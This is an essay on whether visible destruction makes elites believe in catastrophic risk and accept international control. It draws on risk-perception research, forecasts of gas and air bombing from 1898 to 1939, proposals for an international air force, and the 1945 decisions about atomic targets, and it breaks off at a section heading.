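# How visible destruction shapes belief in existential risk and support for international control

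## The claim, the terms and how history can test it

Visible destruction is death and damage that people outside an event can see, either directly or through pictures and reports. Researchers who study dangerous technologies often ask whether leaders take a catastrophic danger seriously only after they have seen something like it happen, and whether they then accept limits on their own states that they would otherwise refuse. The usual example is the atomic bomb. In 1945 and 1946, after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, governments seriously discussed placing nuclear technology under an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, looked to that episode for lessons about artificial intelligence and other new technologies. They warned that it might mislead, because the world had a visceral example of the danger in 1945 and may have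 none before it tries to govern the next technology.

The claim has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that elites will not accept radical control of a technology without visible destruction. The weak version is that visible destruction makes them more likely to accept it, but other things may also lead them to do so.

"Elites" here means, as it does for Zaidi and Dafoe, people who can affect policy directly rather than by voting or protest. They include politicians, officials, senior officers and advisers, as well as leading scientists and industrialists outside government. "International control" means binding rules, or an international body, that limit what states may do with a technology. In the 1940s it was the usual name for such plans for atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe call those plans radical because they would have bound states, and let inspectors intrude on national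 soil, more than the new United Nations Charter did.

The term "existential risk" is harder to apply to the past. It means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and it came into use only in the early 2000s, among philosophers. People in 1945 usually spoke of the end of civilization. Zaidi and Dafoe write that many people of the time, including elites, perceived nuclear technology as an existential risk, but the belief they describe is that atomic weapons would feature in any future major war, wipe out cities and kill millions. Someone could believe this and still expect humanity to survive and rebuild. Evidence that a statesman feared for civilization is therefore not quite evidence that he believed in existential risk in the modern sense, though the difference may be small when the question is what moves people to accept international control.

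### Why seeing might matter

The best-known explanation is a psychological shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named the availability heuristic. People often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, subjects listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of them very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Subjects asked to recall the names remembered about 12 of the very famous ones and 8 of the less famous ones. Another 99 subjects were asked whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

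Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when people cannot recall a similar event, they judge how likely it is by whether they can imagine a plausible story that leads to it. They based this part of the theory on observations, not experiments. They supposed that many readers had felt an accidental nuclear war was more likely after watching a film about one. They also quoted Robert Kates, who had found in 1962 that people on flood plains seldom worry about losses larger than those of recent floods. If a film can affect belief as a disaster does, visible destruction is not necessary, which counts against the strong claim. If Kates is right, experience matters a great deal, but it also limits the size of the losses people expect, so a small disaster (what writers on AI call a warning shot) could leave people expecting only more small disasters.

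Attempts to replicate the findings on availability have had mixed results. Tversky and Kahneman also reported that most people think certain letters, such as K, are more common as the first letter of an English word than as the third, when the reverse is true. The Many Labs 3 project replicated that result in 2016 with about 2,900 participants. The related "ease-of-retrieval" effect, in which how hard it feels to remember something influences a judgment, has been much harder to replicate. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a critique on the research blog Replication Index, attributes some 200 significant results to publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive findings and leave out null ones.

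Research on news coverage counts more heavily against the idea that pictures alone inflate fear. Textbooks often teach that heavy coverage of dramatic deaths leads people to overestimate how common they are, relying almost entirely on a 1978 American study that asked people to estimate the yearly toll of 41 causes of death. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalyzed that study's data together with later repetitions in Germany and Switzerland. Coverage exaggerated dramatic causes in all three countries, but people's estimates reliably did so only in the original study. Further analyses suggested that people draw more on deaths in their own social circle than on what they read. It is unclear how far this applies to atomic war, because people cannot estimate its frequency from deaths among friends and relatives and may have only the media to go on.

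Political scientists emphasize attention rather than probability. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis, disaster or powerful symbol that calls policymakers' attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition to events that are sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of future harm, concentrated on a place or community, and known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*). Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of these events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field.

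A problem can reach the political agenda without leading to a law. Kingdon argues that policy changes when a recognized problem meets a ready solution and favorable politics, and a disaster supplies the problem. Sometimes that is enough, as when the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But DeLeo and colleagues also point to school shootings in the United States, which attract attention but seldom change the law. They cite research suggesting that experience accumulated over several events, rather than a single event, tends to open the way for new policy.

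DeLeo and colleagues studied COVID-19. It fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event badly, since it was neither sudden nor local and officials knew of it before the public did. Yet it took up more of the agenda of Congress and of the *New York Times* than any other recent outbreak of a new disease. By the autumn of 2020 Congress had passed eleven laws in response. These paid for relief, testing and care or loosened the rules of existing programs, and DeLeo and colleagues found none that changed institutions to prevent the next pandemic. The emergency had not ended when they made this assessment, and Congress might have turned to prevention later. Still, the disease had killed more than two million people worldwide by the time they published, and deaths on that scale had so far led to a great deal of spending and little structural reform.

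### Learning from disasters that have not happened

Availability and focusing events explain alarm after a disaster, and a separate line of research helps to explain the calm beforehand. In 2004 Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the odds on a screen. The others pressed two buttons as often as they liked to sample the payoffs, then made one choice for real money. One pair offered a certain loss of 3 points or a one-in-ten chance of losing 32. The certain loss was chosen by 64 percent of the students who had read the odds and 28 percent of those who had sampled the payoffs.

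Most samplers stopped too early. They made a median of 15 draws per problem across both buttons, and on average 78 percent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds would predict. Accepting the certain loss in this gamble resembles taking a precaution, and people who relied on their own experience were much less willing to accept it. Elke Weber, one of the experimenters, later applied the idea to climate change in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* (2006), arguing that recent personal experience strongly shapes how people judge a risk and that people who feel no alarm take no precautions.

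Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description–Experience gap*, tested the possible causes of this gap one at a time. Only the shortage of rare events in people's samples made a significant difference. When they fitted a formal model of choice to their data, people generally gave rare events too much weight, even after learning about them by sampling. On this evidence, people neglect a rare event mainly because they have never experienced it, and those who have experienced it may well give it too much weight.

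A short calculation shows how easy it is never to meet it. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year, and that the years are independent of one another. The chance of a quiet year is 0.99, and the chance of 30 quiet years in a row is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

Under this risk, an official has a 74 percent chance of finishing a 30-year career without seeing the catastrophe, which becomes more likely than not only after 69 years. In Haifa, each student drew a separate sample, so some students always met the rare outcome. Everyone shares the same sample when the catastrophe is global, so if the official doesn't see one in those 30 years, nobody else does either, and nobody can learn from the experience. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will ever survive it to learn from it.

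The same arithmetic shows that a sharp change of mind after a disaster need not be a mistake. Thirty years without a catastrophe have a probability of 0.74 if the yearly risk is 1 percent and 0.97 if it is 0.1 percent, so they favor the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.3. At least one catastrophe in 30 years has a probability of 0.26 at the higher risk and 0.03 at the lower, which favors the higher figure by a factor of nearly 9. A person who reasons correctly should therefore change their estimate much more after one catastrophe than after 30 quiet years, and politicians doing the same does not by itself show bias. However, the calculation suits accidents better than weapons, because a government that drops a bomb on purpose shows what the bomb can do but reveals less about the yearly odds of a war in which both sides use it.

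### Belief, control and possession

Destruction can strengthen people's belief in a danger, their demand for control of it, or their demand to own the weapon themselves. People can easily mistake evidence of one effect for evidence of another, and distinguishing the three makes much of the argument about 1945 clearer.

Stronger belief does not by itself produce a demand for control. Weber allowed that worry about global warming might be necessary but not sufficient for protective action. The gap is even clearer with nuclear weapons. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, regards them as a threat to the species and asks why states that openly recognize the threat have not treated it as a reason to reorder international politics. Someone may fully accept the danger and still conclude that deterrence is the best available answer, or that control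 would be desirable but the other side would cheat.

The same belief can lead governments to want the weapon for themselves. Zaidi and Dafoe record that the use of the atomic bomb in August 1945 led the Soviet Union to accelerate its own bomb project and Britain to restart one it had paused. It also led to wide discussion of proposals for international control, and by the end of the year scientists had formed groups to campaign for them. Counting only how many people the destruction alarmed would group Soviet bomb-builders with American advocates of control, because both took the bomb seriously. It would also miss the possibility that visible destruction makes control harder by showing every government what it stands to gain from the weapon.

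### What can count as evidence

The most useful evidence is a record of what a particular person thought before and after the event, preferably with the reasons, since a change of mind may have another cause. James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, took a hard line on the bomb in 1945, but that December, four months after Hiroshima, he adopted a plan for sharing and eventually controlling atomic technology. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he changed his position after realizing that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviet Union. That reason has little to do with the sight of ruined cities, so his change offers little support for the claim, despite its timing. Public statements need particular care, since governments may also advocate control as propaganda.

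Sometimes the order of events alone can rule out a cause. The physicist Niels Bohr urged international control on President Roosevelt in a memorandum of July 1944, a year before the first atomic test, so seeing the effects of an atomic bomb cannot have persuaded him. This is limited evidence against the strong claim, because Bohr was making a proposal and had no power to accept one on behalf of a state. He had also lived through almost five years of a very destructive war.

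Surveys can show shifts in wider public opinion if pollsters ask the same question before and after an event. Pollsters could not have done this for the atomic bomb, because it was secret until August 1945. Polls of the general public are also only indirect evidence about the views of elites.

Even good evidence of this kind doesn't rule out other explanations. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the American plan for control gained ground in early 1946. Fear of atomic weapons was growing, but people had also just come through an awful war and felt that ordinary politics had failed. The United States had new influence, postwar rebuilding had made new institutions possible, and atomic scientists had enough prestige to be heard. These conditions arrived together, so we can't see what would have happened if one had been missing. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole period as, to some extent,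 a single observation, whose outcome one large shock could have changed. They advise readers to put less weight on the outcome and more on how decision-makers formed their beliefs.

Adding cases helps, but less than one might expect, because the cases are not independent. People who pictured a nuclear war in the 1980s had seen photographs of Hiroshima, so even imagined catastrophes after 1945 were partly based on a real one. Historians also tend to write about dangers that led to a disaster or a treaty, and few books cover warnings that everyone ignored and that came to nothing.

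The two forms of the claim also need different evidence. The strong form is universal, so one clear case of elites accepting radical control because of forecast harm (harm that has not happened, and that people know only from argument, models or fiction) would refute it, and no number of supporting cases could prove it. The weak form is about likelihood, so a single exception would not refute it. Testing it properly would require comparing how often control followed across many similar dangers, some with visible destruction and some without. The handful of episodes since 1898, most of them about weapons and many involving the same few governments, cannot support that comparison.

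## Forecasts of gas and bombing, 1898–1939

### Jan Bloch and the Hague conference

Jan Bloch was a Polish banker and railway builder in the Russian Empire who began studying war late in life. Sapper's *Overcoming War* (2008) traces his interest to the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–1878, when Bloch ran railway transport for the army and concluded that its officers did not understand how industry would change warfare. In 1898 he published a study of the next European war that filled six volumes and more than 3,400 pages.

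Bloch expected defenders with deep trenches, barbed wire, machine guns and rapid-firing cannon to beat back almost any attack. In *The Great War*, Herrmann (2016) summarizes Bloch's forecast that armies would bog down, supplies would fail, and hunger and revolution would end the war. Bloch based this on technical publications, conversations with officers and his own trials on a shooting range. He also made a rough calculation from the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, in which armies had lost about 9 percent of their strength. He reckoned that the newest weapons were 40 times as effective, which would imply losses of 360 percent. He knew this figure was absurd, and took it to mean that states could now destroy far larger armies than they could field.

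Much of what Bloch predicted came true after 1914, but he was less successful at predicting what governments would do. According to the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, he trusted people to act rationally and concluded that a war dangerous to mankind could not break out.

In August 1898 Tsar Nicholas II invited the powers to a conference on limiting armaments, and historians disagree about how much Bloch influenced the decision. Hucker (2015), in *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy*, writes that Bloch's book inspired the invitation, and Sapper calls his influence unquestioned. Stevenson (2018), in *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914*, instead begins his explanation with the cost of guns. In February 1898 the war minister, Aleksey Kuropatkin, told the Tsar about the new French and German field guns. Copying them would cost Russia 130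 million roubles and its rival Austria-Hungary 100 million. Kuropatkin therefore suggested that the two empires put off replacing their artillery for ten years and ban field guns that fired more than three rounds a minute. The foreign ministry turned this into a vaguer appeal to all the powers, partly because it hoped a peaceful reputation would help Russia expand in East Asia.

Both accounts may be partly right. The *Spectator* repeated a report by the *Times* correspondent in St. Petersburg that the Tsar was greatly struck by the book and shocked by the bill for quick-firing guns. But Stevenson's account better explains the timing of the proposal, and Russia's later behavior suggests that Bloch's argument had little influence compared with military advice. In the summer of 1898, before the conference met, the Russian War Ministry decided to adopt quick-firing guns. Nicholas read Bloch's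 book and met him, but came to agree with relatives who wanted the new weapons.

The forecast moved the public more than it moved officials. Hucker records that a women's disarmament league sent The Hague a petition supporting the Tsar's proposals, signed by more than a million people. The British War Office told its delegates that better weapons made wars shorter, citing 77 years of war in the fourteenth century and only 21 so far in the nineteenth. Bloch also argued from military history but reached the opposite conclusion about the next war. The 1899 conference set up a permanent court of arbitration but did not limit armies, budgets or guns.

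### Gas before and after its use

The delegates did agree to two declarations against weapons that hardly existed. One banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The other banned, for five years, dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, opposed the gas declaration. He argued that nobody had yet developed such a shell, so the delegates could not know what they were giving up, or whether gas would be crueler than a torpedo that drowned a ship's crew.

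Most other governments were willing to renounce gas shells despite that ignorance, and perhaps because of it, since they gave up little by promising not to use a weapon that no army had. They would not accept limits on quick-firing guns, which already worked. The ban on bombing from the air supports this reading, because France, Germany and Russia stayed out when it came up for renewal in 1907, after powered aircraft had begun to fly.

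On April 22, 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. Germany could claim it had kept to the wording of the 1899 declaration, because a cylinder is not a projectile. Britain and France soon answered with gas, and all sides later fired gas shells, which the declaration plainly forbade. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the war and injured more than a million.

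The Geneva Protocol of 1925 followed the First World War, in which millions of soldiers had witnessed the suffering caused by gas. It banned the use in war of all poisonous gases, however they were delivered, which closed a loophole in the 1899 Hague declaration that covered only gas projectiles. It also banned bacteriological weapons, which had barely appeared in the war. But states could still make and store gas, there were no inspectors, and many governments joined only on condition that they could retaliate in kind.

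Experience seems to have widened the ban without making it radical, since a state that signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 gave up little that it would need if its enemies also kept the rule. Compliance did not clearly improve either. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had accepted the Protocol. The European armies held back from using gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, but they also feared retaliation, so it is hard to say how much the treaty restrained them. The British government did not rely on the treaty, and issued tens of millions of gas masks to civilians in 1938.

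### The bomber and the knock-out blow

Those masks were for attacks from the air, which worried the British far more than gas on a battlefield. German airships began to raid Britain in 1915, and airplanes followed in 1917. The raids killed about 1,400 people during the war, but Britons had seen nothing like the destruction of a city.

The idea that bombing alone could win a war was called the "knock-out blow." An enemy would ignore the army, attack London and other cities with hundreds or thousands of bombers, and break civilian morale until the government surrendered. Holman (2009), in *World police for world peace*, finds that the aviator Claude Grahame-White and the journalist Harry Harper first worked out the theory in 1916. The Italian general Giulio Douhet made a similar case in *The Command of the Air* (1921). Holman mainly credits P.R.C. Groves, a retired air officer who published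 a series of articles in *The Times* in March 1922, with spreading the theory in Britain. Groves told readers that past raids were no guide to future ones and described thousands of bombers carrying explosives, incendiaries and poison gas.

British writers who had lived through small raids forecast casualties in the millions because they thought the technology had changed. Airplanes were visibly getting faster and larger every year, which helped their case. Recent experience did not limit their fears the way it did for the flood-plain residents Kates studied.

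Fiction had prepared readers to connect air power with world government as well as with ruin. In Rudyard Kipling's story "As Easy as A.B.C." (1912), an Aerial Board of Control runs the world through its monopoly of flight. The best-known example is H.G. Wells's *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), in which airmen rebuild civilization after a catastrophic war and then rule it as a dictatorship. The 1936 film *Things to Come* brought the story to a larger audience. The pamphlet *Frankenstein and his Monster* described aviation as mankind's monster and blamed the danger on the lack of international control.

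Politicians believed in the danger too. Stanley Baldwin, a former Conservative prime minister and then a senior member of the coalition National Government, told the House of Commons on November 10, 1932, that "the bomber will always get through." He argued that the sky was too large for fighters to patrol, so the only defense was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed Britain's. People still quote that part of the speech, but Holman points out that Baldwin also spoke favorably, though without much hope, of abolishing the world's air forces and putting civil aviation under international control. Baldwin thus accepted, at least in principle, the case for radical control of aircraft before bombing had destroyed a city.

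### How the casualty forecasts were made

British officials estimated the casualties from a German air attack by multiplying the weight of bombs Germany could drop in a day by the expected casualties per ton and the number of days the attack would last. They usually assumed 50 casualties per ton, of whom about a third would die.

The multiplier that British officials used to predict casualties per ton of bombs came from German raids on London in 1917 and 1918. German aircraft dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain during the First World War and killed or injured about 4,800 people, or 16 per ton. London's rate was much higher, especially in the first daylight attacks by airplanes. A single raid on June 13, 1917, killed 162 people, more than a tenth of all deaths from raids on Britain during the war. The city was crowded and had few shelters and little warning. Using a multiplier from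 such raids meant assuming that a city would be as badly prepared after months of bombing as it had been on the first morning. Most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the multiplier came from, but they kept applying it to each new Air Staff estimate of German bomb loads.

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British military planning, considered how to compensate civilians for death and injury in air raids. It assumed 60 days of attack, with 600,000 people killed and 1.2 million injured. The assumed tonnage can be recovered from these figures:

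1,800,000 casualties ÷ 50 per ton = 36,000 tons, or 600 tons a day for 60 days.

Later assumptions were worse. Airminded's *The expected holocaust* collects estimates of about 1938 from Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy. Planners then thought that Germany could drop 3,500 tons on London in the first 24 hours and 700 tons a day for some weeks afterwards. The Home Office department for air raid precautions expected 24 deaths and 24 serious injuries per ton. If the attack again lasted 60 days, this gives

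3,500 + (59 × 700) = 44,800 tons, and 44,800 × 24 ≈ 1.08 million deaths.

Military planners expected disorder as well. In October 1936, the Joint Planning Committee of the Chiefs of Staff forecast 150,000 casualties within a week and "angry and frightened mobs of civilians" attacking Royal Air Force aerodromes. The website Weapons and Warfare reproduces the passage.

Bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the Second World War, a tenth of the number that the 1937 committee had expected in two months. The forecast was too high partly because planners assumed that Germany would open the war with an all-out attack on London. Germany did not begin sustained bombing of the city until September 1940, a year after Britain declared war. The planners also greatly overestimated how many people each ton of bombs would kill. At their rate of 24 deaths per ton, 60,000 deaths would have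 taken only 2,500 tons, less than they expected to fall on London on the first day. Germany dropped many times that weight on Britain. The forecasts were one reason for the shelters, evacuation and blackouts that helped to reduce the toll.

The forecasters were partly right. Allied bombing later killed several hundred thousand civilians in Germany, but this took years, and morale did not collapse in the way the theory required.

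Experience and imagination are hard to separate in these forecasts. Officials had only a few raids to learn from, gave the worst of them great weight and multiplied the result by an unprecedented bomb load. In the later 1930s they also had foreign examples. Japanese aircraft had bombed Shanghai in 1932, and newspapers around the world printed reports and photographs of the destruction of the Spanish town of Guernica in April 1937. By 1938, fear of bombing no longer rested almost wholly on forecast harm, as it had in 1922.

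### Plans to take aviation out of national hands

Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that efforts to control aviation may be the closest parallel to the later plans for atomic energy. They cite Waqar Zaidi's 2011 article *"Aviation Will Either Destroy or Save Our Civilization,"* whose title comes from the period. Internationalists made linked proposals to place airlines under an international body and to create an international air force, probably under the League of Nations, to stop aggressors.

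Early proposals for an international air force required little of states. In 1922 Lord Robert Cecil, a Conservative who had helped to create the League, proposed that its members set aside part of their own air forces to crush any sudden air attack. Groves, the chief popularizer of the knock-out blow, called this the most promising suggestion any League member had yet made. In 1927 the psychologist William McDougall went much further, proposing that nations disband their air forces so that a fairly small international force would be the only one and resistance to it would be hopeless.

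Noel Baker, a leading Labour internationalist, published perhaps the most influential plan in 1934. The League would recruit and pay a single air corps loyal only to it. The commander would come from a small country such as Sweden or the Netherlands, because no great power would trust a rival's officer. The bases would also be in small countries, so that no powerful government could seize them. He thought a thousand aircraft would be enough for Europe at first and would cost no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what European states were spending on their air forces.

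Noel Baker believed that national air defense was hopeless, yet he wanted the League's force to have fighters and no bombers. Under his plan, nations would disband their air forces first, so the League's fighters would face only converted airliners, which they could outfly. The fighters could also disable an aggressor by attacking its undefended aerodromes. If an aggressor still went on bombing cities, he expected the League to gather the outside world's civil aircraft and bomb the aggressor's cities until it stopped, so even this comparatively mild plan included the threat of killing civilians as a last resort.

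Airliners weakened any plan for air disarmament, because a state could abolish its bombers and still convert its passenger planes into bombers. A committee whose secretary was the journalist Jonathan Griffin proposed that a corporation called World Airways own every aircraft and aerodrome. No country could supply more than a tenth of its staff. Post offices would sell its shares to the public, and the corporation could not insure its property against war, so that shareholders would lose money if a war broke out anywhere. In wartime, the member states outside the conflict could send the corporation's aircraft against an aggressor by a two-thirds vote.

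Proposals for an international air force and international control of civil aviation had wide support. In its 1935 manifesto, Labour promised to propose abolishing national air forces, placing civil aviation under international control and creating an international air police. The League of Nations Union, the main British society supporting the League, adopted a version of the air force proposal in 1934. Winston Churchill wrote favorably of the idea in 1929 and in 1936 became president of the British section of the New Commonwealth, a society that campaigned for an international police force. France, Spain and other states submitted plans for an international air force or international control of civil aviation to the Disarmament Conference in Geneva in 1932 and 1933.

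British support for international control was weaker than it looked, since Labour was in opposition and Churchill was out of office. The French proposal came from a government in power, and it is the best evidence that a great power would consider radical control before bombers had destroyed a city. But France also feared a revived Germany, and a League force would have helped to protect it even if bombers had posed no threat to Paris. The British government would not commit itself to international control, and Griffin accused it of falsely claiming that other countries would refuse. Britain also wanted to keep the right to bomb for "police purposes" in remote regions, as it already did in parts of its empire. Germany left the conference and the League in October 1933, and the conference lapsed the next year without a treaty.

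J.M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, argued that no nation would let the League decide questions of war and peace for it, and that Europe would have to form a federation before it could have a common air force. Supporters of such a force replied that states had already given up much of their right to make war when they joined the League. This reply was sound in principle, but it left unclear why a government that distrusted its neighbors would hand over its aircraft first. The pacifist Helena Swanwick argued that an international force would probably arrive too late to stop a surprise attack and could then only devastate the aggressor's people. She also warned that the threat might even encourage a state to strike first if it expected the League to rule against it.

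Supporters of an international air force also disagreed about what it should do. Some wanted it to have only interceptors, while L.E.O. Charlton, a retired air commodore and a socialist, was willing to let it bomb an aggressor. By 1937 Germany and Italy clearly would not join, and Charlton then called for a force of about 3,000 aircraft, a third larger than the largest national air force. The original plan was for general disarmament, but he was now proposing an alliance with a larger air force than Germany's.

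### Control, rearmament or appeasement

Fear of the bomber led people to support three different policies. Groves and many other conservatives concluded that Britain needed an air force as large as any within striking distance. Much of the left preferred disarmament, and internationalists of every party wanted international control. Charlton changed his position soon after the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. He wrote that there was no time left to build an international force and that Britain had to rearm faster.

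Holman attributes the appeal of an international air force to two beliefs that grew together after 1918. People thought that bombers were unstoppable and that international law backed by institutions could prevent war. As the League failed in one crisis after another, they still believed the first but grew less confident in international law, and the plans lost support. On this account, fear of bombers made people want a remedy, and how much they trusted other states determined which one they chose.

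Zaidi (2021), in *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, gives more weight to aviation's apparent ability to keep the peace. Most observers thought that aircraft had policed large imperial territories cheaply and effectively, and internationalists concluded that a world organization could enforce its decisions with an air force. If this is right, some of the support for international control came from the apparent success of aircraft in the colonies and had little to do with fear of a future catastrophe. The two explanations are compatible, but Zaidi's makes the episode weaker evidence that forecasts of harm alone can persuade people to accept control.

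Historians disagree more sharply about how far the fear of bombing explains appeasement. Uri Bialer, in *The Shadow of the Bomber* (1980), put that fear at the center of British policy between 1932 and 1939. Neville Chamberlain's remarks to his cabinet lend this some support. After flying back from a meeting with Hitler in September 1938, he told them that he had looked down on London, imagined a German bomber on the same course, and wondered what protection he could offer the thousands of homes below. But he had wanted a settlement with Germany well before then. R.A.C. Parker, in *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993), argued that Chamberlain had real alternatives and chose conciliation because he believed in it. Other historians point to Britain's limited money, its scattered empire and the memory of the trenches. The casualty forecasts probably made a policy that Chamberlain already favored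 look more urgent, rather than causing it.

Britain began to expand its air force in 1934 and put increasing effort into fighters and radar later in the decade. Much of the case for international control had rested on the assumption that no defense could stop a bomber. By 1939 fighters and radar had undermined that assumption, and a government that could hope to shoot bombers down had less need of foreign cooperation.

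Few people in 1932 had seen a city destroyed from the air, but almost every adult in Europe remembered a war that had killed millions of soldiers. Internationalism had grown out of that war, and so had the League, which was supposed to command the new air force. Baldwin's speech and the French plan show that statesmen could take radical control seriously based on a forecast about one weapon, but not that they would have done so without an earlier catastrophe.

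An international air force came closest to existing after the bombing had actually happened. The United Nations Charter, signed in June 1945, lists air forces first among the military means available to the Security Council, and Holman thinks the order was deliberate. The Charter went further than anything the governments had accepted at Geneva, though it still relied on contingents that each state would lend. The governments signed it after nearly six years of war, but also as members of a victorious alliance. The plan for a standing force failed within a few years as that alliance broke up.

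## Why the atomic bomb was first used on cities

In the spring of 1945, a small group of Americans was deciding how to reveal the atomic bomb, which almost none of the delegates then drafting the United Nations Charter in San Francisco had heard of. The Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build the weapon, expected to have one by August. American aircraft dropped the first on Hiroshima on August 6 and the second on Nagasaki three days later. A US government survey estimated that the bombs killed 70,000 to 80,000 people at once in Hiroshima and 35,000 in Nagasaki. Most were civilians, and thousands more died later of injuries and radiation sickness.

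Officials and scientists had argued since 1944 about how to use the bomb, and partly about what other governments would have to see before they understood it. *Performative Violence and the Spectacular Debut of the Atomic Bomb* (Byun and Carson, 2025) reconstructs this argument from official documents. Several of the people involved assumed that a description or a harmless test would not be enough. They were acting on a version of the claim that people need visible destruction to understand the weapon, which no one could yet check.

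### A desert demonstration

Some scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, disliked the idea of dropping it on people. In September 1944 Captain William Parsons, who ran the laboratory's ordnance division, told General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, that they wanted to explode it in an American desert in front of foreign observers instead. Parsons predicted a political and military "fizzle" because a desert, unlike Times Square, was not a place "where the human and material destruction would be obvious." He had observed Port Chicago, a California naval yard where munitions had exploded by accident that July, and he expected even the crater to be unimpressive. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, told Groves that he agreed completely with Parsons.

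A more senior attempt failed in the same month. According to *The Rules of Civilized Warfare* (Malloy, 2007), Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who helped oversee the project from Washington, could not interest Secretary of War Henry Stimson in a demonstration without casualties, which they had proposed as part of a plan for international control. Before anyone had seen an atomic explosion, Bush and Conant expected that an enemy with a few such bombs could devastate cities at the start of a war.

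The idea of a harmless demonstration came up again on May 31, 1945, over lunch at a meeting of the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise President Truman on atomic policy. The physicist Ernest Lawrence had suggested giving the Japanese a striking one. In August, Lawrence recalled that Oppenheimer could think of none "sufficiently spectacular" to convince them that resistance was useless. Groves and others agreed that only an attack on real buildings would convince them. OSTI, the US Energy Department's office of scientific information, lists further objections: the bomb might fail, and the Japanese might shoot down the plane or bring American prisoners into the area. The discussion was informal and the accounts of it date from after the bombing, so it is hard to know which objection mattered most.

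The first atomic test, in the New Mexico desert on July 16, gives some reason to doubt Parsons's prediction. The test killed nobody, yet Groves's deputy, Thomas Farrell, reported that everyone seemed to feel present at "the birth of a new age" and that people had to witness the explosion to realize what it was. His report suggests that seeing the explosion mattered, but it gives no evidence that deaths were needed to impress observers. However, these observers had worked on the bomb and knew what it would do to a city, so foreign visitors might have been less impressed.

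### A military target

The first target that senior American officials discussed was a Japanese fleet at Truk, a naval base in the Pacific. The committee that supervised the bomb project favored this target in May 1943. One member suggested Tokyo, but others wanted the bomb to fall in deep water so that the Japanese could not easily salvage it if it failed to explode.

Malloy argues that engineering decisions then led planners toward cities as targets. Los Alamos was designing five versions of the bomb, some meant to explode underwater against ships. Early in 1944 it set the underwater designs aside to save time, which left a bomb that exploded in the air and spread its blast as widely as possible. It would flatten light buildings but do much less damage to warships or bunkers. The aircraft also had to fly at about 30,000 feet to escape the blast, and Parsons doubted that bombers could hit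 anything small from that height. By May 1944 he was planning to explode the bomb at whatever height would ruin the most "dwellings and factories." Malloy finds no serious discussion of the implications in Washington until the spring of 1945.

By then the Target Committee, a group of scientists and officers, was choosing among Japanese cities. According to its May 12 minutes, in Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945), the members agreed that any small military target should lie inside a much larger area that the blast could damage, to reduce the risk of wasting the bomb through bad aim. On May 28 they decided to aim at the center of a city and ignore its industrial areas, which were small and mostly on the outskirts.

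General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, did not know of this when he spoke to Stimson the next day. He proposed attacking a purely military target first, such as a large naval installation. If that failed, the United States could name several manufacturing areas and warn people to leave them before destroying any of them. On May 30 Marshall and Stimson refused to approve the Target Committee's list.

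On May 31, after Marshall had left, the Interim Committee settled what kind of target to bomb. Someone pointed out that one atomic bomb on an arsenal would do about as much damage as the air raids Japan was already suffering. Oppenheimer said the sight would be tremendous, with a brilliant light rising 10,000 to 20,000 feet. Stimson said they could not concentrate on a civilian area but should impress as many inhabitants as possible. James Conant then suggested a vital war plant that employed many workers and was closely surrounded by their houses, and Stimson agreed. The compromise let officials call the target military while accepting that the bomb would kill many civilians.

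### An attack with a warning

Officials could also have told people to leave a city before bombing it. On May 14 they considered announcing the first test publicly, which would have warned Japan indirectly. They decided against it because an announcement would weaken the effect of the first attack and might lead Moscow to demand a share in atomic work. On June 1 the Interim Committee unanimously advised using the bomb without warning Japan what kind of weapon it was (U.S. Army, 1957). One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, later withdrew his support for withholding that warning.

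Stimson also hesitated. On July 16 he suggested to Truman that a warning should come first, but James Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, opposed this. American aircraft dropped leaflets telling people in Japanese cities to evacuate, but Byun and Carson point out that those of late July and early August did not list Hiroshima and that they warned of ordinary firebombing.

### An undamaged city

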